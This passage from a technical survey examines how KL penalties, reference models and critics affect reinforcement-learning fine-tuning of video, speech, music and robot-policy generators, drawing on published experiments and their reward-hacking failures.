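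However, a harmless prompt can still produce an unsafe image. Liu and colleagues' detectors flagged 6% of images made from ordinary photo captions. Some were probably false alarms, but the penalty would help preserve the images that really were unsafe. Adversarial prompts are also designed to look harmless. A safer rule would check both the prompt and the image before applying the penalty, much as GARDO selects individual images to penalise.

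The original model can also be useful on unsafe prompts if training compares the policy with the original model's response to a safe rewrite of the prompt. Several text-encoder methods already do this by moving the representation of an unsafe prompt towards the original model's representation of its safe counterpart. AlignGuard's pairs apply the same idea to images. The policy then has a target on every prompt, so it doesn't have to learn what to draw instead from the safety signal alone.

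The experiments support preservation terms in general more than they support limiting the KL penalty to harmless prompts. None of them trains the same generator with the penalty on all prompts, on harmless prompts only, and on no prompts, and compares the results at the same unsafe rate. AlignGuard comes closest, but its harmless-prompt term also trains the generator to be safe.

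## Video generators: the KL penalty, exploration and the cost of training

Leading open video generators are flow models, so the training methods for images carry over with little new mathematics. The main differences are that each sample takes far more computation and the rewards are less reliable. Both differences matter for the KL penalty, because running a reference policy adds computation, and drifting from that policy is more dangerous when the reward is unreliable.

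### Few samples, and rewards that favour still clips

In *Geo-Align*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model that re-films an existing video along a new camera path. The model has only 1.3 billion parameters and makes 81-frame clips, yet 140 rounds of training took 64 GPUs about 130 hours, or roughly 60 GPU-hours per round.

The compute needed for video training also keeps groups small. *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Meituan, describes training a 13.6-billion-parameter model using GRPO with four videos per prompt, whereas DeepSeekMath used 64 answers per question. With four samples, the estimate of a group's standard deviation is typically off by about 40% if the rewards follow a bell curve. Meituan's team therefore divides every advantage by the largest standard deviation among all the prompts in the batch. If one group has a standard deviation of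 0.02 and the largest is 0.2, that group's advantages are a tenth of what ordinary GRPO would give. The policy then learns less from differences that may be noise in the reward.

The team also starts all four videos from the same noise and adds fresh noise at only one denoising step, chosen from the first six of 16. The videos are identical up to that step and sampling is deterministic afterward, so any difference in reward comes from the noise added there. This assigns credit to individual steps without the critic that some image systems needed, but each group of videos trains only one step.

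Rewards are a harder problem. An image model that scores a video frame by frame can't measure motion, so a still clip can score well by repeating one good frame. When Meituan's team trained on the image reward HPSv3 alone, the videos became static. The team counteracted this by adding a second reward model for motion quality. They trained it on greyscale video because it otherwise gave higher scores to particular colours.

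Li and colleagues had to prevent a related shortcut in Geo-Align. If the reward had compared only the shape of the camera path, the model could have produced a slow movement of the right shape when asked for a fast one. They therefore used an estimator that recovers real distances.

Standard automatic tests can miss such failures because a motionless clip has no flicker or jerky motion. In Geo-Align's comparison, an older model called ReCamMaster had the best scores for flicker and smoothness but followed the camera path less accurately than the model Li and colleagues started from.

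Human labels are slow to collect. *Reg-DPO* (Du, Gong and colleagues, 2025) reports that professional annotators needed about 20 seconds for each five-second video and 10 days for 9,788 pairs. Only 10.9% of the pairs had both a clear difference and a good preferred video. The *Step-Video-T2V Technical Report* (2025) proposes periodically retraining the reward model on new human labels as the policy changes. This would help keep the reward valid, which is one purpose of the KL penalty, but it would require more labelling.

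### Four systems, none of which tested the penalty

Two further systems from April 2026 differ in approach. *AesRM* (Han, Wei and colleagues, 2026) built reward models from art-school experts' judgements and used them to train Wan2.2, an open video generator. *A Systematic Post-Train Framework for Video Generation* (Xue, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained an in-house model.

| Source | KL penalty on the video model | Clipping | Reason given | Ablation of the penalty |
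|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LongCat-Video Technical Report* | Yes, weight 0.0003 | No | Stability | None |
| Han and colleagues, GRPO run | Yes, strength not reported | Yes | None | None |
| Xue and colleagues | No | Yes | Follows DanceGRPO | None |
| Li and colleagues | No | Yes | Exploration | None |

DanceGRPO, which trained HunyuanVideo without the penalty, didn't publish a comparison either.

LongCat-Video's KL term could have been a formality carried over from the standard GRPO objective, but it also appears in the final objective, the training algorithm and the list of settings. The team changed how the penalty varies with noise. Flow-GRPO's penalty weighs late denoising steps far more heavily than early ones. Meituan's team multiplies the penalty by t/(h(1 − t)), where h is the step size, which removes this imbalance except where a cap on the noise applies. For each video, this leaves

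β · (9/8) · ‖v − v_ref‖²

The team reweights the reward part of the loss similarly, to speed up learning at the noisiest steps. Its ablation tests the two reweightings together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty itself.

The penalty was probably weak. After reweighting, a video with an advantage of 1 pushes the velocity by 1.5 times the noise added at that step, while the penalty pulls it back by 0.000675 times its distance from the reference. Even if that distance were as large as the noise, the pull would be about 1/2,000 of the push. The real gap is smaller because much of the push is random and cancels across the 256 videos in a batch. Still, most of the protection against reward hacking may have come from the four rewards, as the team suggests.

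The GRPO objective for AesRM includes the KL penalty, but Han and colleagues relied mainly on Flow-RWR, which is supervised training on high-quality videos. It gives more weight to videos that most clearly beat the model's own attempt. The Flow-RWR loss has no reference policy, and the training videos limit the model's drift instead.

On UniRM, a general-purpose judge, the original model scored 2.817. Plain fine-tuning on the same videos raised the score to 2.892, and weighting the videos with the better AesRM model raised it to 2.911, so most of the gain came from the videos rather than the reward. GRPO with AesRM reached at most 2.864, but it differs too much from weighted fine-tuning for the lower score to be evidence against the KL penalty.

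*AesRM* also contains an example of reward hacking despite a KL penalty, in the training of the reward model itself. Han and colleagues used GRPO, with a listed β of 0.1, to train the model to compare pairs of videos on three dimensions. On one dimension, 78% of the training pairs were labelled "no difference", and the model learned to give that answer even when its written reasoning described a difference. Giving partial credit for choosing either video largely fixed this. The "no difference" answer was probably already common under the reference policy, in which case the KL penalty would have done little to discourage it.

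Xue and colleagues followed DanceGRPO in dropping the KL penalty for their video model and gave no reason of their own. In the same project, they also used GRPO to train a language model that rewrites users' prompts, but kept the penalty. They trained both models on rewards for video aesthetics and agreement with the prompt, so the reward doesn't explain the difference, which seems to come from combining two existing training recipes.

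They also report, in one sentence and without data, that MixGRPO, a method that adds noise at only some denoising steps, tends to suffer "reward collapse" on video when those steps are few. Their remedy adds noise at just one step per video. All videos for the same prompt share that step, and different prompts use different steps. If this fixed the problem, having few steps with added noise can't have been the whole cause.

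Clipping matters more without a KL penalty. The published formula divides the policy ratio by a factor λ before clipping, to even out the size of updates across noise levels. If λ is 0.5, however, the ratio for an unchanged policy becomes 2, which is already above the usual upper limit, so an above-average video would produce no gradient. The code presumably applies the factor differently, since training improved results by 31% in human artists' overall comparisons. Agreement with the prompt improved only modestly, which Xue and colleagues attribute to an inaccurate reward model.

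### Geo-Align and the argument from exploration

Li and colleagues say they removed the KL penalty because they wanted the model to explore camera paths unlike those in its earlier training. The penalty would have kept it close to a model that had never learned such paths.

This argument is only partly right. At the start of training, the policy is identical to the reference, so the penalty is zero and doesn't restrict what the policy tries. Exploration comes from the noise the sampler adds. The penalty matters later, when it pulls the policy back from what it has learned. A better argument is that the reference is a poor guide on unfamiliar paths because it follows them badly. It is still a good guide to what a street or a face should look like.

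To preserve this in other ways, Li and colleagues' Geo-Align added three rewards for visual and motion quality to the two for camera movement, trained only the self-attention layers and kept clipping. Li and colleagues measured the camera path with a different estimator from the one used in training, which makes the results more convincing. The table shows how the errors changed at normal and faster camera speeds.

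| Camera speed | Position error before | After | Rotation error before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0140 | 0.0123 | 1.369 | 1.216 |
| 1.5 | 0.0157 | 0.0129 | 1.548 | 1.549 |
| 2.0 | 0.0161 | 0.0153 | 1.925 | 1.882 |

At double speed, the position error fell by 5% and the rotation error by 2%, compared with 12% and 11% at normal speed. We would expect the opposite pattern if freedom from the reference model mainly helped with unfamiliar movements. Fast paths may simply be harder to learn, so these results don't refute that explanation, but they give it little support.

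In the reward ablation, when Li and colleagues trained only on the quality rewards, the rotation error rose from 1.46 to 1.61. The model had lost some of its camera control, which those rewards don't measure and nothing else in the objective protected. Adding the camera rewards brought the error down to 1.39. A KL penalty might also have preserved camera control, but no run included one.

Visual quality did not collapse in the full system, and most scores rose slightly. That is reassuring only for a run of 140 rounds with most of the network frozen. A longer run that trained every layer could drift much further. The tests also did not measure variety.

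### How the reference should vary with noise

In *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how strongly a DPO loss should tie the policy to the reference model at each noise level. They collected 182,000 comparisons of videos from 12 generators, with separate labels for visual quality, motion quality and agreement with the prompt, and adapted Diffusion-DPO to flow models.

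Diffusion-DPO compares errors in predicting noise, whereas a flow model predicts velocity. The two squared errors are related by

noise error = (1 − t)² · velocity error

Substituting this into the loss replaces the constant β with β(1 − t)². The strength is 0.81β at t = 0.1 but only 0.01β at t = 0.9, so the derived formula barely constrains the policy to stay near the reference at the noisiest steps.

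In their experiments, this version concentrated on those steps, which led to reward hacking and visual artefacts. A constant β made training more stable and gave better results on all three qualities. Liu and colleagues chose the constant without deriving it, by analogy with ordinary diffusion training, where dropping a similar theoretical weight improves samples. Meituan's team also evened out its penalty across noise levels, but did so to speed up learning. Neither result settles whether video needs a reference model, but the first shows that a penalty spread badly across noise levels can fail even when its average strength looks reasonable.

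Du and colleagues trained a video generator with DPO, using real videos as the preferred examples and generated ones as the rejected examples, so they needed no human labels. Real and generated videos are easy to tell apart, so the loss fell quickly. But the model could lower the loss while getting worse at modelling both kinds of video, as with Diffusion-DPO on images. Training often collapsed into grid-like blurring, even though the loss included a reference policy.

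As a remedy, Du and colleagues add ordinary supervised training on the real video, which in theory keeps guiding the model after the preference signal has faded. By default, however, they set the weight of the new term equal to the current strength of the preference signal, so the two fade together. In effect, the preferred video counts twice as much as the rejected one. They report steadier training and better videos, with diminishing returns from higher weights.

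### What a reference copy costs

The most visible effect of keeping a frozen copy of the model is the extra memory it uses. At two bytes per parameter, the copy takes about 27 GB for LongCat-Video and 2.6 GB for Geo-Align's model. Full training with the common Adam optimiser needs roughly 16 bytes per parameter for weights, gradients and optimiser state. The frozen copy needs no gradients or optimiser state, so it adds about an eighth to that total.

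The memory a reference model takes up on each GPU depends on how a team divides the model. Meituan's team used a system that splits the gradients and optimiser state among GPUs but keeps the full weights on each one. A separate reference handled the same way would take up 27 GB on every GPU. Other systems also split the weights, which makes the reference much easier to fit.

The reference also has to process each noisy video that the penalty covers. Suppose that generating a video takes N denoising steps, that training uses w of them, and that a backward pass costs about twice as much as a forward pass. The reference then increases the computation by a share of

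w / (N + 3w)

With LongCat-Video's 16 steps and one trained step, this share is 1/19, or about 5%. If training used all 16 steps, it would be 25%. Guidance doubles the passes for both models, so it doesn't change these shares. Decoding and scoring each video adds compute, which makes them smaller.

Low-rank adapters remove most of the extra memory needed for the reference model. They are small weight matrices added to the model, and training changes only these matrices. Switching them off recovers the original model, so one set of large weights can serve as both policy and reference. The reference still needs its own forward pass. This works only if the model without the new adapter is the intended reference, so any adapter from an earlier training stage has to stay on.

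LongCat-Video used adapters for reinforcement learning, so it didn't need a second copy of the model as a reference, although the technical report doesn't describe how the team obtained the reference. Geo-Align changed only its self-attention layers, so it could also have saved memory by keeping the original versions of just those layers for a reference.

The extra computation is a stronger objection to using a reference model in pair training, which generates no videos during training. The policy runs forward and backward passes on both videos in a pair, and the reference's forward passes add about a third to that computation. Du and colleagues say the frozen reference and the paired data both contribute to extreme memory use in models above 10 billion parameters. Avoiding this extra computation and memory use would require a reference-free loss such as MaPO's.

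In reinforcement learning for video, the KL penalty may add compute mainly by slowing progress, as it did for Flow-GRPO on images. At Geo-Align's rate of 60 GPU-hours per round, 50 extra rounds would take 3,000 GPU-hours, over a third of what the original run used. Adapters do not reduce this extra compute.

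## Speech and music: the KL penalty kept, and prosody lost all the same

Many speech generators are language models that generate audio tokens instead of text. A codec turns recordings into discrete tokens, the model learns to generate these one at a time, and a decoder turns them back into audio. Inworld's *TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical design, in which a LLaMA text model has 65,536 audio tokens added to its vocabulary and generates 50 tokens for each second of speech. RLHF works almost the same way for these models as it does for text, and the KL penalty is just as easy to compute. Other speech generators are diffusion or flow models, and training them raises the same problems as training image models.

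Speech also has an automatic reward that is easy to compute. A speech recogniser transcribes the output, and a program calculates the share of characters or words that differ from the requested text. But this check covers only part of what people want, as GenEval's object counts do for images. Listeners also care about prosody, the rhythm, stress, and rise and fall of pitch in speech.

### Accurate speech that listeners disliked

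In *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* (2025), Shin, Ahn and colleagues trained a voice for Korean call centres. They trained Llasa, an open speech generator with a billion parameters, on 36,000 hours of Korean and then on 18 hours of one speaker's customer calls. Next they ran GRPO on 1.6 million texts, with a reward that combined the character error rate with a measure of a speech recogniser's confidence in the correct text.

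To compare the results, 27 listeners cast 596 votes on which of two clips had more natural pitch and flow. Shin and colleagues turned the votes into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

| Model | Character error rate | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.90% | 1150 |
| GRPO on accuracy | 2.20% | 754 |
| GRPO on accuracy and speaker similarity | 42.63% | 879 |
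| DPO, round 1 | 5.80% | 1097 |
| DPO, round 2 | 3.60% | 1190 |
| DPO, round 3 | 3.30% | 1064 |

The model trained with GRPO for accuracy had the lowest error rate of any system in the test, including three commercial ones, but also the lowest listener rating. It scored 396 points below the original model, which on the usual Elo scale means listeners would prefer the original about 91% of the time. Its pitch also varied less than the original's, consistent with the listeners' ratings.

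The original model made few errors, so there was little accuracy left to gain. Much of the remaining reward probably came from the recogniser's confidence, and an even, predictable voice may be the easiest to recognise.

*Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text-to-Speech with Large Language Models* (2025), from the same month, used the same two kinds of reward and reported more natural speech. The starting models may explain the difference, because Shin and colleagues had just tuned theirs on lively conversation and it had more expression to lose.

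They then added a reward for sounding like the target speaker. The model still spoke the text, but it often failed to produce the token that ends the recording, so its outputs ran far too long. Listeners nevertheless rated it above the accurate but flat voice.

### Whether a KL penalty was active

Shin and colleagues don't say whether their GRPO runs used a KL penalty, and they mention no KL term or coefficient. They cite DeepSeek's papers, where the GRPO objective includes the penalty, but it isn't safe to assume they kept it. Thinking Machines' *rl hyperparams*, a guide to one current training tool, lists 0 as the default coefficient, 0.01 as light, 0.05 as moderate and 0.1 or more as strong.

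The endless outputs suggest that any KL penalty was weak. If the reference policy has a 99% chance of ending the recording at a given point, a policy that always continues there adds at least log 100, or 4.6 nats, to the divergence with that one token. A moderate penalty should discourage this.

Speech also lost expression in a later experiment where the strength of the KL penalty is known. In *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to speak lines from Chinese television dramas, given descriptions of the scene and the characters. They used GRPO with a KL penalty towards the supervised model (β = 0.001).

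Their reward for style uses a second speech model, which receives the generated line as context and then predicts the actor's real recording of the same line. The style score is the average log-probability of the recording's tokens, since the recording should be easier to predict if the two share a style. In a separate test, when two clips differed by more than 0.1 on this score, listeners preferred the higher-scoring one more than 80% of the time. Unlike the accuracy reward, this method needs a real recording of every training line.

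The full reward is

0 if the character error rate is above 20%, and otherwise style score + 15 − 10 · (error rate)

Ren and colleagues then removed each part of the reward in turn. Listeners rated how well the speech suited the character and scene, on a scale from 0.5 to 5.

| Training | Character error rate | Style score | Listener rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 3.33% | −4.725 | 3.18 |
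| GRPO on accuracy | 0.78% | −4.752 | 2.33 |
| GRPO on style | 61.14% | −4.590 | 1.15 |
| GRPO on both | 1.13% | −4.636 | 3.58 |

Training on accuracy alone made the speech flatter and lowered the rating by 0.85, even though the objective included a KL penalty. Training on style alone gave the best style score but the worst speech, with fixed patterns of sound repeating at the end of lines. A KL penalty is supposed to limit this kind of ordinary reward hacking, but this one evidently didn't, at a tenth of the strength that Thinking Machines calls light.

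The 20% threshold makes the policy learn to speak clearly before it learns style. Suppose seven of the eight outputs for a prompt get a reward of about 10.3 and one garbled output gets 0. The standard deviation is then about 3.4. After GRPO divides by it, the garbled output has an advantage of −2.65, while a style difference of 0.1 between two clear outputs shrinks to 0.03. Style starts to matter only in groups where every output is intelligible.

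### Why a penalty on tokens can miss intonation

The weak KL penalty explains the repeated sounds, but a stronger one might still not protect intonation, because flat speech is often quite probable under the reference policy.

Suppose the reference policy reads a sentence flatly one time in 20. A policy that always reads it flatly, and is otherwise unchanged, has a divergence of log 20, or about 3 nats. If the sentence lasts five seconds at 50 tokens per second, that is only 0.012 nats per token. Compare this with a stream of noise in which the reference gives each of the 250 tokens a probability of one in a thousand, for a divergence of about 1,730 nats. GRPO measures advantages in standard deviations of the group's reward, so the penalty can be put in the same units:

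| β | Cost of always reading flatly | Cost of noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 1.7 |
| 0.04 | 0.12 | 69 |
| 0.33 | 1.0 | 571 |

With β at 0.04, the value DeepSeek used for mathematics, the penalty rules out noise but hardly affects flat speech. Penalizing flat speech by a full standard deviation takes a β of about 0.33, which would also suppress many useful changes. The penalty cannot give pitch more weight than any other feature of the sound. It also compares probabilities one token at a time, whereas a listener hears monotony over a whole sentence.

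These figures are calculated rather than measured. Ren and colleagues' ablation varied the reward but not β, so it doesn't show how much expression a stronger penalty would have preserved.

### Replacing the reward with preferences

Shin and colleagues' own remedy was DPO on human choices. In each of three rounds, the current model generated clips, people chose one clip from each of 200 pairs, and the model trained on those choices. Each round used only new pairs, and its reference policy was the model from the end of the previous round.

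The paper says that DPO restored prosody, but DPO started from the original model, not the one GRPO had flattened, so there was no lost prosody to restore. Its results should therefore be compared with the original model's rating of 1150. Only round 2 beat that rating, and its 40-point lead corresponds to winning about 56% of comparisons. Each of the nine rated systems had about 130 votes, so sampling error could explain the lead. The evidence is stronger that DPO avoided the collapse GRPO caused.

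Round 3 scored 126 points below round 2. Shin and colleagues suggest that the pairs became less informative as the policy improved, but that would explain a plateau better than a fall. The moving reference may also have contributed, since nothing in round 3 tied the policy to the original model. Kang and colleagues had found that letting the reference drift without limit ruined images.

Shin and colleagues conclude that the reward, not the optimiser, caused the failure. That is plausible, but their comparison changed both. A GRPO run with a reward model trained on the same kind of human choices would separate their effects.

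### Keeping the penalty and adding rewards

Companies that build speech products have mostly kept GRPO and widened the reward. TTS-1 used both clipping and a separate KL penalty towards the reference model. The *TTS-1 Technical Report* describes clipping as preventing large deviations from the reference model, although clipping limits only the size of each update. Its account of the training doesn't give the KL penalty's strength.

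TTS-1's reward gave equal weight to word accuracy, similarity to the speaker and predicted sound quality. Reinforcement learning lowered the average word error rate from 7.9% to 6.3% for the smaller model and from 6.9% to 5.1% for the larger one. Combining accuracy with speaker similarity did not destabilise training, as it had for Shin and colleagues. The extra quality reward, a different way of combining the scores or a stronger KL penalty could each explain the difference. None of the three rewards measures prosody directly. Human listeners compared the finished models with other companies' products, not with their versions from before reinforcement learning, so the votes can't show whether reinforcement learning made the speech flatter.

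Xiang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS*, describe a broader reward. Their system has a language model that writes speech tokens and a flow model that turns the tokens into detailed sound, and each has its own stage of reinforcement learning. In the language model's stage, GRPO has a KL penalty towards a frozen reference and four rewards:

- Content, which checks the words directly from the tokens.
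- Duration, which discourages outputs of unusual length.
- Diversity, which discourages mechanical, repetitive delivery.
- Prosody, which favours plausible timing and pauses.

The last two cover qualities that the KL penalty protects poorly, but timing and pauses are only part of prosody, and nothing in the list covers pitch. *Multi-Reward GRPO for Stable and Prosodic Single-Codebook TTS LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses a similar mix of rewards for intelligibility, speaker similarity, length, entropy and prosody.

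Xiang and colleagues also choose the training data to limit what the policy can damage. The first phase leaves out dialects and prompts with style instructions, because the basic reward doesn't measure whether the speech follows them. The second phase adds dialects and a reward for getting them right. Xiang and colleagues exclude outputs with repetitions or a missing end token from the GRPO update, whereas the role-play system gives garbled speech a reward of zero. Excluding these outputs keeps one extreme case from distorting the group's statistics, but it also means that GRPO doesn't directly train the policy to avoid such failures.

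The flow model's stage is closer to image training because it adds noise to the sampler, as Flow-GRPO does. It rewards speaker similarity, intelligibility and sound quality. The description of this stage mentions no KL penalty. The language model stays frozen, so this stage can't change the tokens that carry the words and much of the delivery, but it could alter the fine detail of the voice.

Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS ranked first on a public leaderboard of blind listener votes in July 2026, in a statistical tie with the next system. Its training produced speech that people like, but the ranking can't show how much the KL penalty, the four rewards and the choice of data each contributed.

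Li, Rech and colleagues (2026), in *EmphTTS*, trained a much smaller part of the system. They wanted a flow-based generator to stress the words a user marks, and cited the collapse Shin and colleagues reported as a reason to reward emphasis directly. They note that GRPO suits a diffusion generator less naturally than a language model, so they froze the generator and trained only a small network that chooses the recording's length. The options run up to 30 seconds in steps of a tenth of a second, so the network's probabilities and KL divergence are simple to compute. The KL penalty had a β of 0.04.

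A score for placing emphasis correctly rose from 0.67 to 0.75, and the word error rate on the same test fell from 4.5% to 3.3%. Listeners preferred the new version's emphasis 44% of the time and the old version's 30%, with ties making up the rest. Ratings of how human the speech sounded barely changed. This is good evidence that a reward can improve one aspect of prosody, but the study didn't test GRPO without the emphasis reward, so it doesn't show that the reward prevented a collapse.

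### Diffusion speech and the original training loss

*DLPO* (Chen, Byun and colleagues, 2024) compared different penalties for fine-tuning WaveGrad 2, a diffusion speech model that generates a sound wave directly by denoising. It treated denoising as a series of decisions, an approach DDPO and DPOK had introduced for images. The reward was UTMOS, a model that predicts how natural people would find a recording. A second model of speech quality, NISQA, served as an independent check.

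DLPO penalises the policy for getting worse at the task it originally trained on:

penalty = β · ‖added noise − predicted noise‖

Unlike the KL penalty, this compares the policy's prediction with the noise that was actually added, so DLPO needs no reference copy.

| Method | Restraint | UTMOS | NISQA | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 2.90 | 3.74 | 1.5% |
| DDPO | None | 2.69 | 2.96 | 2.1% |
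| DPOK | KL penalty in the loss | 3.18 | 3.76 | 1.1% |
| KLinR | KL penalty in the reward | 3.02 | 3.73 | 1.3% |
| DLPO | Original training loss | 3.65 | 4.02 | 1.2% |
| Training loss alone | No UTMOS reward | 3.16 | 3.45 | 1.4% |

Without a penalty, the speech became steadily noisier. The reward fell too, so this wasn't reward hacking. The policy failed to learn the task at all, probably because the training method lacked parts other than the KL penalty. As Chen and colleagues describe it, their version of DDPO multiplies each update by the raw UTMOS score, without the original's per-prompt baseline or clipping. Deng and colleagues had found that DDPO on images became unstable when either was missing. The penalties may have stabilized a training method that a baseline would also have stabilized.

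A later version of the paper, *Fine-Tuning Text-to-Speech Diffusion Models Using Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), argues that KL penalties help speech only a little because sound must stay coherent over time and the penalty may limit exploration. The experiment doesn't establish either explanation. Chen and colleagues gave all three penalties a weight of 1, although a KL divergence and a denoising error have different scales, so the KL versions could have done better with another weight.

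DLPO's anchor may also have a weakness. According to the published algorithm, training adds noise to the policy's own audio, not to real recordings, so a policy that produced dull speech and denoised it accurately would receive only a small penalty. Ordinary diffusion training on real recordings would not have this weakness.

In a listening test, 11 people preferred an earlier version of DLPO to the original model in 67% of comparisons and preferred the original in 14%. The listeners did not compare DLPO with the two KL methods, so the evidence that DLPO beats those methods comes from UTMOS, which DLPO was trained on, and NISQA. Neither test measured whether pitch became less varied.

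### Music, where the penalty still needed a listener

*Sequence Tutor*, one of the first papers to use a KL penalty, applied it to music. Google DeepMind's *MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin and colleagues, 2024) kept the penalty when fine-tuning MusicLM, which generates music as tokens from a text description. It used REINFORCE with a critic as a baseline, but no clipping.

The music model was trained in three versions. The first used automatic scores for sound quality and for how well the music matched its description. The second used a reward model trained on 300,000 choices by members of the public, who had picked the better of two clips. The third started from the finished first version, which also became its reference policy, and was trained on the public's preferences. Excluding ties, raters preferred these versions to the original in 83%, 74% and 87% of comparisons, respectively.

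The KL penalty did not prevent over-optimisation. When MusicRL was trained on sound quality alone, the music's scores from the preference model started to fall after 10,000 steps. Training on the preference model went wrong sooner, in under 2,000 steps, and too much of it made the music match its description far less well. Cideron and colleagues therefore chose when to stop by checking the scores and listening to the music, and kept the versions from steps 10,000, 2,000 and 1,000. Black and colleagues had inspected DDPO's images in much the same way, but instead of using a KL penalty, whereas MusicRL needed both.

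The preference model predicted the public's choice in only 60% of new pairs, the same rate at which the researchers' own choices agreed with the public's. The automatic scores did worse, at 53% for sound quality and 52% for matching the description. When the preference model received only three to five seconds of a clip, its accuracy fell to 56%, which suggests that some of what people enjoy in music develops over a longer stretch, as intonation does in speech.

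Later music systems have often used DPO. *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (Herremans and Roy, 2025) describes one such system, DiffRhythm+, a diffusion model for full-length songs that trains on several measures of musical quality at once. The paper also notes that MusicRL's 300,000 choices remain private, so other researchers can't use them to test how much of its success depended on the KL penalty.

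## Robot policies: why the critic came back

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes a camera image and an instruction, such as "put the carrot on the plate", and outputs movements. OpenVLA, an open model built on the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2, writes each movement as a few tokens, one for each dimension of the movement. Each token represents one of 256 values, and OpenVLA uses the 256 least-used tokens in Llama's vocabulary for these values. Training code for language models therefore runs on OpenVLA with few changes, and researchers adopted GRPO along with that code. But PPO usually performed better than GRPO when researchers compared them on robots.

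### Acting in a world

When a language model writes a token, the next state is the old text plus that token. A robot's next state also depends on friction, how the object was lying, and things the camera doesn't show. OpenVLA gets a single image and has no memory of earlier ones, so it may be unable to tell whether the robot is still holding an object hidden behind the gripper.

A robot also makes many decisions per attempt, typically between 80 and 500 actions in the simulated tasks below. GRPO gives all of them the same advantage. If the robot drops a cup, picks it up again and finishes the task, the drop gets as much credit as the recovery. These errors average out over enough attempts, as they do for denoising steps in image generation, but a long episode has more of them.

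GRPO also needs several attempts at the same problem, which are easy to get with text. In simulation, *RLinf-VLA* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) has a setting that resets every robot in a group to the same state. With a real robot, someone would have to put the carrot back in the same spot after every attempt, and a small error could change the outcome. A critic doesn't need matched attempts, because it predicts the expected reward from whatever state the robot is in.

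### PPO, GRPO and DPO on one robot model

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, trained OpenVLA with all three methods in the ManiSkill simulator. A robot arm had to pick up one of 16 objects and put it on a plate, with varying positions and tables. The reward was 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1.0 for placing it. They used the same kind of low-rank adapter for every method and ran each with two random seeds.

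PPO consistently beat GRPO and DPO, which made little progress. Liu and colleagues show this gap only as learning curves, without final figures. They report that the PPO policy succeeded 94% of the time on the training tasks, compared with 78% for a policy trained to imitate 16,000 demonstrations. When the arm started in an unfamiliar pose, the success rates were 80% for PPO and 34% for imitation.

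They suggest that GRPO fails because each action changes the environment in a non-stationary way, which may destabilise the advantage estimates, but they don't test this. Partial observation is unlikely to be the whole reason, since PPO's critic uses the same single image as the policy.

Their GRPO setup may explain more. All the episodes running in parallel formed one group. In the basic version, these episodes had different objects and positions, so an episode could get a high advantage because its start was easy. Deng and colleagues had seen DDPO become unstable on images when it used one average for all prompts. In a second version, every episode in the group started from the same state, which made the comparison fair. But if the whole batch was one group, each update depended on a single object in a single position.

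Another problem was that one of their reward formulas computed the mean and standard deviation only over nonzero rewards, so it discouraged a failed grasp more than doing nothing. Suppose one robot grasps and places its object, earning 0.1 and 1.0, and another grasps its object and drops it, earning 0.1. The mean of the three rewards is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.42, so the second robot's grasp gets an advantage of −0.71. A robot that never touches its object has no rewards to add up, so its advantage is 0. Liu and colleagues also tried a version that counted the zeros, but every version of GRPO still did worse than PPO.

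DPO was at a different disadvantage, because contrasting episodes from the same starting point are hard to collect. The team instead inferred preferences from the rewards of recorded episodes. The method they adapted originally used a richer reward, but they left it out to keep the comparison fair. They suggest that the sparse reward made good and bad episodes hard to tell apart, and that the recordings differed too much from what the policy encountered when it acted.

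### A critic without a second network

Language model developers dropped the critic partly because it took up as much memory as another copy of the model. Liu and colleagues avoided most of that extra memory by having the critic share the policy's transformer. They added a small three-layer network that takes one of the transformer's internal vectors as input and outputs a single number.

Giving the critic its own transformer led to similar rewards, but training was 35% slower and needed 81.3 GB of memory, compared with 44.4 GB for the shared design. The main experiments took about 42 hours on one GPU with the shared design. Saving memory is therefore a much weaker reason to use GRPO here than it was for text.

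The internal vector at the first action token gave higher and steadier rewards than the one at the last action token, or all of them joined together. One likely reason is that the later vectors also encode the movement the policy has just chosen, but a baseline should estimate how promising the situation is before the robot acts.

*Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (Ren, Lidard and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reached a similar result with diffusion policies. It fine-tuned small diffusion models that generate a short block of actions by denoising. Training them involves one decision process nested inside another. The inner process is the one DDPO used, with a block of actions in place of the image and the robot's situation in place of the prompt. An image generator runs this process only once. In the outer process, the robot carries out the finished block, receives any reward and reaches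 a new situation, and denoising begins again from fresh noise.

If training covers 10 denoising steps per decision, an episode of 100 decisions becomes a chain of 1,000 steps. Other researchers had expected policy gradients to work badly on such long chains. Ren and colleagues dealt with the length partly through where they put the critic. In its simple form, their advantage is

advantage = γ^k · ( reward still to come − V(s_t) )

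where s_t is the robot's situation at decision t, k is the number of denoising steps still to come, and γ is a number below 1 that gives noisier steps less weight. The critic V receives only the situation, never the half-denoised actions. It therefore separates good decisions from bad ones, but all the denoising steps within a decision share the same credit, apart from the weighting. In their ablations, a critic that also received the denoised actions made training less efficient and less stable, and on hard tasks leaving the actions out was crucial. They suspect that the randomness of diffusion policies is the reason.

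The method predates most work on GRPO for robots and wasn't compared with it. A policy trained with it only in simulation completed a furniture assembly task on a real robot in 16 of 20 attempts.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *π_RL*, extended this nested process to π0 and π0.5, two much larger VLAs that generate actions with a flow model. In π0, they tested one critic that used the output of the vision-language part, which processes the image and instruction, and another that used the part that denoises actions, averaging its predictions over the denoising steps. The critic on the vision-language part predicted rewards more accurately and led to slightly better policies, even though it didn't receive the robot's joint positions. They still chose the other critic for π0 so that it would have that information.

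A critic also has to learn before it is useful. In ManiSkill, the success rates of both models dipped at the start of training and recovered as the critic's predictions improved. Liang and colleagues had found a similar weakness in image training, where a critic that didn't start training before the model led to worse results than GRPO.

### The comparison on other models

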